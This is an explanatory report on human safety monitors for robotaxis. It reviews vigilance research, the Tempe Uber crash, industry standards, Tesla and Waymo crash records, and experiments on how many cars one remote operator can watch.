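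A driving-simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues, published in 2013, compared the tiredness caused by monitoring with the tiredness caused by driving. In one condition, gusts of wind pushed the simulated car off course, so participants had to keep correcting it. In another, the car drove itself and participants only monitored it. Thirty minutes was enough to change how participants felt. Calvert and colleagues report that the wind left them distressed and overloaded, while monitoring left them disengaged. When an emergency followed, monitoring, rather than the harder work of correcting for the wind, reduced their ability to brake or steer.

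The participants' reports of tiredness also seemed to reflect the change before their driving got worse. This is mildly encouraging because a monitor may know when they need a break. But a city can't use a simulator to learn how often a paid monitor on a real street will miss an error, because the simulated driving is simplified and brief, and nobody gets hurt. Calvert and colleagues point out that simulator studies also miss the effect of the time of day on fatigue unless the researchers plan for it.

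People also don't drive normally right after taking control. In the British Venturer experiments, which used both simulated and real automated vehicles, participants drove more cautiously than before, particularly in their speed, for up to 55 seconds after taking over. This caution is harmless on an open road, but the participants knew about the planned handover in advance. Other experiments have found that people take over less well in dense traffic, where robotaxis operate for much of the day.

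After testing 25 professional bus drivers in a simulator, two other researchers concluded that an ordinary license shouldn't automatically qualify someone to drive even a partly automated vehicle. The Minneapolis ordinance would have required monitors to have an ordinary Minnesota license.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on a test drive without passengers, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to prevent such collisions. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

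| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
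| 1.2 | Recognizes an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again without them. Its developers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

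Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation required braking harder than 0.71 g, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. If gentler braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system wouldn't brake hard just to lessen the impact. The design left the hardest cases to the operator, but the system didn't alert the operator until the car was less than four meters away.

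The safety driver was too distracted to help. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 355 meters. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. She might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was finishing a curve. When it came out of the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, the operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. If she had noticed Herzberg as soon as the radar detected her, she would have had 3.5 seconds. A person with the 1.5-second reaction time assumed earlier would have stopped in time in either case,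 though with only 0.4 seconds to spare in the first.

Uber had little reason to think the safety driver was a bad employee. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included closed-course exercises with motorized dummies as pedestrians. She had run the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance at the end of 2017. She would also have met the reported terms of the Minneapolis ordinance, because she was licensed and had immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator.

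Uber had a camera pointed at the operator in the Tempe crash, but supervisors almost never checked operators' video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these checks, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

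She was also alone in the car. Until the fall of 2017, a second Uber employee sat in the passenger seat, watched the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for the notes. The tablet made notes easier to take, but the driver had to look away from the road to use it. Fortune (2019) reports that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that Cruise, a competitor, used two people per car.

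The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board calls the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency." That seems to me only partly right, because she chose to stream a show rather than losing focus involuntarily.

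She had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes, which suggests the cause was trust built up over many uneventful runs rather than a long shift.

The crash also shows how relying on a monitor can weaken a car's other protection. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system working, varying Herzberg's movement in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, Volvo's system would probably have done more to protect Herzberg than the safety driver did.

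### The driver's seat and the passenger seat

A monitor in the driver's seat can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear. The industry's definition of a test driver requires all four. A monitor in the passenger seat, as in Tesla's first Austin robotaxis, usually has only the controls the company provides.

| Error | Monitor in the driver's seat | Passenger-seat monitor with only a stop control |
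|---|---|---|
| Car fails to brake for a pedestrian | Can brake or steer | Can stop the car, if the control brakes hard enough |
| Car heads into wet concrete | Can brake or steer | Can stop the car |
| Car drifts toward oncoming traffic | Can steer back | Can stop, possibly in the oncoming lane |
| Car brakes sharply for nothing | Can accelerate | Can do nothing useful |
| Car stalls on a railway crossing | Can drive off | Has to rely on the software or remote staff |

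How hard a stop control brakes matters as much as how fast the monitor presses it. Suppose it slows the car at a comfortable 3 meters per second squared, about a third of the hard braking in the earlier example. From 30 mph, the car then needs 30 meters to stop instead of 10. Doubling the monitor's reaction time from 1.5 to 3 seconds would add the same 20 meters. A regulator that accepts passenger-seat monitors should therefore ask how hard the stop control brakes.

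A control that only switches off the automation is even worse when the driver's seat is empty, because pressing it could leave a moving car with nobody driving it. Uber's test cars had such a control, a red knob on the center console, which was a reasonable way to take over when someone was in the driver's seat.

The passenger seat is more useful for a second monitor than for the only one. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the person beside them took notes and watched the road as a backup.

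### What good practice asks for

The main American standard for monitoring from inside the car is J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, from the engineering organization SAE. It covers in-vehicle test drivers of prototypes and excludes remote driving. The 2020 revision added guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group (SAE, 2020).

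That guidance (AVSC, 2019) starts with hiring. Candidates need at least three years' driving experience and a recent record free of serious violations. They should like new technology without trusting it naively. Training moves from the classroom to a closed course, where instructors make the automation fail on purpose, and then to supervised driving on public roads. Drivers may not have personal phones in the driver's seat.

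The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. Two hours is long given the research on vigilance, because a monitor whose attention fades within 15 minutes may still have an hour and three-quarters to go. The consortium acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers, and points companies to the federal limits for other jobs, such as 10 hours of driving for someone carrying passengers. But those jobs keep people busier than watching a car drive itself. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its staff to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two.

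AVSC also recommends using a camera or similar system to watch the in-car monitor. The system can warn a monitor who looks away, or record the trip for a supervisor to check later. Immediate warnings are clearly better for preventing a crash, as Uber's unwatched recordings showed. The system Uber later installed chimed when the monitor looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Several seconds is still longer than most of the margins in the stopping-distance table, and an eye-tracking camera can't easily detect whether someone is thinking about the road.

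The advice is to have at least two people aboard during early testing, with a clear division of work. It would be expensive if a city made this a permanent rule.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, has a similar guide. PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), covers selection, training, skills tests and refresher courses. A companion specification, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, covers ensuring that operators can intervene when necessary, including in emergencies. It sets a higher standard than having someone in the seat, because the company must be able to rely on that person.

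In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman recommends that every company testing on public roads follow J3018, the American standard, but finds it "a bit light" on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk. The standard seems to be based on the assumption that trained drivers are effective. He wants companies to monitor how well their safety drivers perform, and to build takeover controls to the same safety standard as other critical car electronics so that they work when needed.

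Safety drivers' performance is hard to measure because the usual statistic counts only the errors they catch. New York City asks companies how often their safety drivers had to take control, but a low number could mean either good software or inattentive drivers. To tell which, a company would have to search its recordings for errors that nobody corrected, including harmless ones. It could also test drivers by deliberately introducing faults. AVSC rightly says never to do this on public roads, but drivers on a closed course expect something to go wrong, so they will probably seem more alert than they are at work.

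These documents also deal with testing, while most of the proposed city rules would apply to passenger service. Calvert and colleagues expect monitors to find it harder to stay attentive during passenger service. Shifts may be longer, the vehicles should need help less often, and the job may last for years, long enough for a monitor's own driving skills to fade. One remedy in the research is to have the monitor drive manually part of the time. A robotaxi company could do that fairly easily, though passengers might question why they were paying for a robotaxi that a person partly drives.

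### Better software, worse monitors

If monitors catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, a car with better software could in theory be more dangerous. Whether it is depends on how fast the monitors get worse compared with how fast the software improves.

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the monitor misses one in ten, so that one error goes uncaught every 10,000 miles. If the software improves to one error every 5,000 miles, but the monitor relaxes and starts to miss six in ten, an error goes uncaught about every 8,300 miles. The improved car is then slightly more dangerous. These miss rates are invented, but the danger is real for a car that is good without being very good.

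The danger has a limit, because nobody can miss more than all of the errors. If the software improves more than tenfold in this example, the combination must be safer than it was at the start, even with a monitor who is fast asleep. More generally, a monitor who begins by missing one error in ten can't cancel out an improvement greater than tenfold. (This treats all errors as equally serious, and the rare ones that remain could be worse.)

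A poor monitor may still be better than none. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would make about 40 dangerous errors a week if it made one every 100,000 miles. Even if monitors caught only a quarter of them, that would be ten a week, which supporters of a permanent requirement can fairly say is a lot.

But at Waymo's average of about 190 miles a day, a single car would go roughly 526 days between such errors. Several people would share the monitoring, so each might wait years for the two seconds in which they were needed. Cameras, breaks and training can slow the loss of attention, and companies that use monitors should have all three, but these measures seem unlikely to keep anyone ready for that long.

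## Crash records with and without a person aboard

The surest way to measure an in-car monitor's effect on crashes would be a randomized experiment. A company would run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, with monitors in a random half of its cars, and compare the number of crashes in each half. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Existing crash records come from fleets that differed in much more than whether someone was aboard.

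### The nearest published comparisons

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. It covers Uber's human drivers in 2020, automated cars with safety drivers up to November 2022, and Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars between March 2022 and August 2023. The cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as Uber's drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than that, and Cruise's more often.

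The supervised cars came from several companies and did most of their driving earlier, so the two groups differed in software as well as staffing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that safety drivers made Waymo's cars worse. The samples were also small, and Chen and Shladover warn that the data can't settle whether the automated cars were safer than human drivers.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and lists every contact Waymo's cars had with anything else. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo also simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. If the simulated car hit something, the operator had presumably prevented a collision.

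This method compares each car with itself, which removes differences in software, street and hour. It could also yield a catch rate, the share of collisions operators could have prevented that they did prevent. But the company has to assume how the other driver or the pedestrian would have reacted. The operators were also testing the cars, which probably keeps people more alert than passenger service does.

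Insurance claims could also help. Chen and Shladover describe a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that separated miles driven with safety drivers from miles driven without them. The driverless cars had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The study pooled data from San Francisco and Phoenix, two cities with very different driving, but a company that can separate its claims this way could presumably also compare claims from the same city and software version.

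### Tesla before and after the monitors

Tesla has removed monitors from a working passenger service, so its crash record may show what effect they had. The service opened in Austin on June 22, 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. According to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, the employee kept a finger on a button that would stop the car.

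That September, Tesla began using highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat. Higher speeds may explain the move. Electrek suggests another explanation, that a person in the driver's seat may have kept the service outside stricter Texas rules for driverless cars, which took effect the same day. The move probably applied only to some trips, since Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, still describes monitors in the passenger seat when discussing crashes through November.

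Tesla began removing the monitors in Austin on January 22, 2026. It started service without them in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver in the fall of 2026 because Tesla lacks California's permission to carry passengers without one. The crash tallies below have no separate figure for the Bay Area, which would have been a useful comparison.

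Fortune (2026) estimates that the monitored fleet had covered more than 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, with 14 crashes. The only available tally for the driverless cars comes from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* draws on Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

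| Phase | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| Driverless, January to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |

Tesla's cars went about 45 percent farther between crashes after the monitors left, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If crashes are independent random events, the counts are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 65 percent lower to about a third higher without monitors. Tesla also changed its software and added cities between the two phases.

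The mileage is uncertain as well. Jacobs compares nine crashes between July and November with 500,000 miles and gets one crash every 55,000 miles. Fortune puts the distance through November at 700,000 paid miles, which would make the rate one every 78,000 miles, almost the same as in the driverless phase. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors in all, but no mileage is available for the five that don't appear in Fortune's total.

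Compton (2026) reports that Tesla claimed on its July earnings call to have driven 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents". Motorhead, however, counts six crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars by the end of June. They can both be right if "notable" excludes minor contacts, though that leaves Tesla to decide which crashes matter.

The fleet's crash rate per mile fell after late July, if it had driven 380,000 miles by then and nearly 2 million by the end of September. On those figures, it had its first nine crashes at a rate of about one every 42,000 miles, and about 15 more over the next 1.6 million miles, or one every 107,000. Motorhead argues that the cars have since become less safe because monthly crashes rose from three in July to nine in August and six in September, but the mileage figures suggest that crashes rose because the cars drove far more.

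Some crashes in the monitored phase had little to do with the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a July 2025 crash in which a monitor asked for help and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove the car over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor aboard who might have been expected to see the obstacle. Perhaps the monitors assumed that the remote operators could see it too.

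Tesla's two-seat Cybercab began carrying passengers in September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts four crashes without a supervisor and four with one. The driverless crashes all happened in Austin, while the supervised cars, which have steering wheels and pedals, crashed in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Tesla has not published how far each group had driven, so their crash rates can't be compared.

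### Waymo's record with nobody aboard

Waymo has far more driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's own totals of 170.7 million miles through December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million of these miles, driven from 2021 through 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't crashes, along with two whose descriptions were missing, which left 736.

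Many of the 736 crashes were tiny bumps that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, setting aside the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver aboard. For comparison, they used about 900,000 police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them.

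Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. The San Francisco comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars stayed mostly in the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas.

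Injury crashes were 81 percent less common, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt.

The study is a preprint and depends on judgment calls, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and counting every "maybe" made Waymo look worse. More importantly, the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating the average driver doesn't show that Waymo would beat a sober, careful one. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

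Other studies, mostly by Waymo and its partners, have similar findings. The company's latest peer-reviewed analysis, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. As of March 2026, Waymo's website listed 10 intersection crashes with a reported injury, compared with 262 predicted from its human benchmark. The gap was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 57 compared with a predicted 102.

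An insurance study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from Waymo's cars being new.

The insurance institute calculated crash rates only for Waymo's driverless cars, so its study doesn't compare them with monitored ones. But its data give a rough idea of how many crashes a monitor could have prevented. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes, or one every 5 million miles. A car driving 190 miles a day, Waymo's average in February 2026, would take about 72 years to drive that far.

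A monitor might also have prevented a few crashes that other people caused, for instance by noticing a reckless driver early. One crash every 5 million miles is still about 40 a year for a fleet that covers four million miles a week. But a monitor couldn't have prevented all of them. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told CBS News (*Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. At 17 mph, the car would have traveled about 11 meters before a monitor with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds touched the brake.

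### Why the raw figures mislead

Tesla's rate of one crash per 57,000 miles is not directly comparable to Waymo's one per 780,000, because Tesla's figure includes every crash the company reported to NHTSA, while Waymo's includes only those the insurance institute judged serious enough to warrant a call to the police. The gap therefore doesn't show that monitors are useless or that Tesla is 14 times as dangerous.

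In Austin, Tesla's crash rate relative to human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Human drivers there had one police-reported crash about every 287,000 miles, according to Teoh and colleagues. If all 14 of Tesla's crashes count, its monitored cars crashed about five times as often. But Teoh and colleagues also found that only 22 percent of crashes across all automated vehicles would have merited a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or one every 265,000 miles, which is close to the human rate.

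The true figure is probably in between, because the reporting rules changed. Until June 2025, NHTSA required reports of any physical contact. On June 16 it introduced damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Tesla opened its service six days later, so its reported crashes should include fewer trivial bumps than the older ones the institute examined.

Police records also undercount crashes by human drivers, because more than half go unreported. Jacobs gives the national average as one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one crash every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported ones. Tesla's record looks worse against the first figure than the second, so critics and defenders can each choose the comparison that suits them.

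Many crashes are also weak evidence about either the software or the monitor. The automated car was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes in the institute's data. A monitor can do almost nothing to stop another driver from running into the back of a robotaxi at a red light. But a robotaxi can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason, so the researchers had to rely on written descriptions to decide who was responsible.

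These descriptions are often incomplete. Tesla asked NHTSA to redact parts of its reports as confidential business information, and Engadget reports that the two remote-driving crashes became public only after the redacted text was released. Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In two of them, Tesla hadn't marked a remote operator in the relevant field, so a researcher who sorted by that field would have missed them.

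The roads differ too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Tesla's monitored cars used highways from September 2025. A company also tends to put monitors in its cars when it enters a new city, when its software has driven there least.

A fleet with monitors may therefore crash more often simply because companies use monitors while their software is immature, just as hospital patients die more often than people at home because they are sicker. Data from more miles can't remove this bias if companies take the monitors out only once their software is good.

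Comparing the kinds of crashes rather than their number partly avoids this problem. A safety driver can brake before the car hits something but can rarely stop another driver from hitting the car. If safety drivers help, their cars should hit something in a smaller share of their crashes. The totals below combine the categories that Teoh and colleagues list for the 158 police-reportable crashes with a known type of operator.

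| Driver aboard? | Crashes | Automated car struck the other party or object | Automated car was or may have been the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53 | 4 (8 percent) | 4 (8 percent) |
| No | 105 | 17 (16 percent) | 19 (18 percent) |

Cars with a safety driver aboard caused a smaller share of their crashes, as one would expect if the drivers caught some of the software's errors. This is the best evidence in the published records that they do, but it is weak, because it depends on four crashes and the two rows mix different companies and years. Cars with drivers could also have caused just as many crashes per mile, and had a smaller share only because other people ran into them more often.

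To calculate crash rates, researchers need to know how far each group drove, but no national rule requires companies to report that. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles. California collected mileage and disengagements during testing, but Chen and Shladover found that companies stopped reporting them to the motor vehicle department once they began commercial service, which was also when the monitors left.

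Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. This would take little extra work, since companies already know how far their cars drive. A regulator could then compare the crash rates of supervised and driverless cars from the same fleet in the same city and month, though detecting a modest difference would take many millions of miles of driving.

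### Failures that crash counts leave out

Even complete and accurate crash statistics would omit much of what worries cities. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may hit nothing, but someone could die because of the delay. A car that passes a stopped school bus, as Waymo cars did in Austin, usually doesn't hit a child.

A monitor in the driver's seat, even an inattentive one, helps most when roads are blocked. During the 2025 power outage in San Francisco, drivers could have manually driven Waymo's stalled cars through the dark intersections. A monitor with only a stop button could not have done this, and neither could a passenger in a Cybercab without a steering wheel.

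School buses are a harder case because the monitor has to be watching. But a bus with flashing lights and an extended stop sign is large and usually visible for several seconds, so a monitor has more time to react than when a child runs out from behind a parked car. A person aboard would also see the bus directly and could correct a remote worker who had told the car to proceed.

Crashes into fixed obstacles should be even easier for a monitor to prevent. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had caused collisions with chains, gates and other barriers. An attentive monitor in either front seat could have stopped a car before it reached a closed gate, although a thin chain might be hard to see at night.

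But Tesla's first weeks in Austin suggest that a monitor won't necessarily prevent every error that a person aboard could prevent. CBS News reports that NHTSA contacted the company after videos showed its cars driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly. The cars had monitors aboard, but the monitors had only a stop button, which is little help with either error.

A city that wants human monitors mainly to keep driverless taxis from blocking fire engines should pay less attention to crash rates and ask companies how often and for how long their cars block streets. To enforce its planned fines for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, California will need someone to record those delays, but a city would need records of shorter ones too.

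## One person watching several cars from a control room

Someone has to notice that a robotaxi is blocking a street before anyone can move it. A remote monitor in a control room can watch several cars at once and pass any car in difficulty to a colleague. Unlike a remote assistant, the monitor doesn't depend on the software to detect its own errors, and remote monitoring takes fewer people than putting a monitor in every car.

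### What the screens show

In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) draw on visits to two control centers and on experts who had worked at others. They wrote it at MITRE, an American research organization, with industry support. They describe fleet monitoring as mostly a matter of dashboards and data feeds. They say each car should send at least its position, speed and direction, and preferably also its battery level, its mechanical health and whether it has a passenger.

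By one estimate, updating the supervisor's map every one to ten seconds may be enough. At 30 mph a car covers 134 meters in ten seconds, so a map that refreshes every ten seconds can show that a car has stopped but not that it has just swerved around a cyclist.

Video shows far more, but it strains the mobile network. An automated car can produce terabytes of data in a few hours, and most of it can't be uploaded until the car returns to its depot. Rudin and colleagues suggest that cars could send fewer frames per second while driving normally and more when a remote worker has to deal with a problem. This saves bandwidth, but it gives the remote worker the poorest picture of the cars that most need checking by a person, those that report no problem.

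A remote worker helping a single car can have much more to look at than someone watching several. One research design that Rudin and colleagues describe has seven screens. Three show live video from the car, three show its technical state, incoming requests and a map, and the seventh is a touchscreen for sending the car suggestions. Someone watching five or more cars may get one forward-facing picture of each. Unlike a monitor on board, they also can't hear a siren through the window or feel the car brake.

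An operator can most easily spot a car that has stopped for no obvious reason or hasn't moved after the light turned green. Repeated hard braking, swerves and slowly drifting sensor readings are harder to spot on video, but software can flag them. Rudin and colleagues also propose recording where cars often get into difficulty, so that staff can look at the right video feed before a car arrives. That should help with a confusing junction but not with a new hazard, such as a trench dug that morning.

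### How a case passes to a colleague

Wolf and colleagues describe a sequence in which no remote operator watches a car in normal service, and the fleet manager sees only status data such as the car's position. If something seems wrong, the fleet manager asks a remote operator to check. The software can also request that a remote operator watch a complex situation before the car has to stop.

The remote operator then connects to the car and can let it continue or order it to make a minimal risk maneuver. If the car stops and can't simply set off again, the operator switches to remote assistance or, where the law allows, remote driving.

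Wolf and colleagues assign supporting a car and overseeing the fleet to different people, because earlier research suggests that one person can't do both at the same time. Understanding one street well enough to give advice takes most of a person's attention. The drawback is that the person supporting the car begins with no knowledge of the scene and needs time to understand it.

A limit on how many cars each person watches is incomplete unless a colleague is free to take over. If one car needs a takeover and nobody else is free, the watcher must either leave that car where it is or stop watching the others. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, cites earlier researchers who asked how many extra operators a group of vehicles needs for such cases.

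### The Coventry experiment

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching with helping. They tested watching without helping at Coventry University in England.

Twenty-four people each watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated cars, with one 15-minute trial for each fleet size. Bogg and Birrell's follow-up paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), describes the participants' 50-inch screen, which was divided into equal sections, one for each car. Each section played a recorded drive through a simulation of the Coventry area, seen from the car's forward camera.

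A timer showed how long each car had been stationary, and a short message gave the reason, such as "Stopped In Congestion." The border around the picture was green while the car was moving. It usually turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds, and it turned red if the car could not determine whether it could move again.

Most stops were harmless and lasted about 20 seconds. About once every 10 minutes, each car made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers designed to prompt an intervention. The car might request help, stay still after the light turned green, get boxed in at a junction, or stop without giving a reason. Participants had to identify cars that needed help and hand them to an imaginary colleague.

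| Cars watched | Longer stops expected in 15 minutes | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Some participants handed over cars that didn't need help |
| 5 | 7 or 8 | Situation awareness peaked, and monitoring was at its best |
| 7 | 10 or 11 | Monitoring was still at its best |
| 9 | 13 or 14 | Participants could cope with a temporary surge, though accounts differ |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around each car well enough to anticipate what comes next. In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond.

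The university also says performance "dropped considerably" at nine cars, but according to the paper's abstract, people could manage surges of up to nine "without significant performance degradation." Both could be true if the abstract means statistical significance, because a visible drop among only 24 people may not be statistically significant. Making nine cars the normal load based on this experiment would be unwise.

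Participants watching three cars had little to do and began to micromanage. This is the more surprising result, because a city might expect fewer cars per person to be safer. Needless handovers occupy a colleague whom another car may need, and on a real street they could delay passengers.

This suggests that the number of problems matters as well as the number of cars. With five cars, participants faced one of the longer stops about every two minutes. If a company's cars had problems a tenth as often, a watcher would need 50 of them to be equally busy, and nobody could follow 50 video feeds. A limit of five to seven therefore suits cars that stop about as often as those in the experiment. With a more reliable fleet, someone watching five cars might be as bored as the participants who had three.

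### What the experiment leaves out

Fifteen minutes is a small part of a working shift, and research on vigilance suggests that attention can fade within that time. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring. Trained staff might do better at first, but they would also have months to become complacent.

Because the drives were recordings, unnecessary handovers didn't disrupt anyone's trip and missed problems didn't hurt anyone. More importantly, participants were looking for stopped cars, so the test shows how many cars a person can check for breakdowns but not how many they can protect from collisions. Nobody had to prevent an imminent crash, and the test didn't measure whether participants would notice a moving car doing something illegal.

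Some commercial plans have one remote worker supervising more than 30 vehicles. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) question such plans because remote staff understand the situation less well than someone aboard and have less chance to intervene in time. Such ratios are easier to defend if staff only answer requests, as Waymo's do.

BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), also known as BSI Flex 1887, is a British guide for companies that employ remote operators. Now in its second version, it covers how to select and train operators, check that they remain competent, design their workstations and manage risk. It deals with people who assist a car or take over the driving, as well as those who monitor it.

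The guide and the experiments aren't independent, so agreement between them shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Highways News' *Coventry University researchers at the forefront of new standard* reports that Birrell, Bogg and their colleague Kevin Vincent contributed to the guide's first version as Coventry researchers. A second laboratory testing the five-to-seven range with longer shifts would provide stronger evidence.

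### When an expected alert is missing

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports what happened when the border failed to change color. In each trial, the researchers altered the last event for one of the cars so that the car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds without its border turning amber. Half of these stops required an intervention and half were harmless, such as a long wait for a passenger.

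Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected participants to miss more problems without the alert.

Bogg and Birrell explain this partly by action bias, the preference for doing something over waiting. A stationary car also feels like an unfinished task, and people were more likely to step in the longer it stood still. An amber border seems to have eased the pressure to intervene by suggesting that the software had detected the delay. This alert reduced needless interventions, but it also made people less likely to help a car that was really stuck.

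The test was small. The 24 participants did four trials each and saw 96 altered stops in total, 48 of each kind. Each altered stop was that car's last event of the trial, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task may have contributed to the difference.

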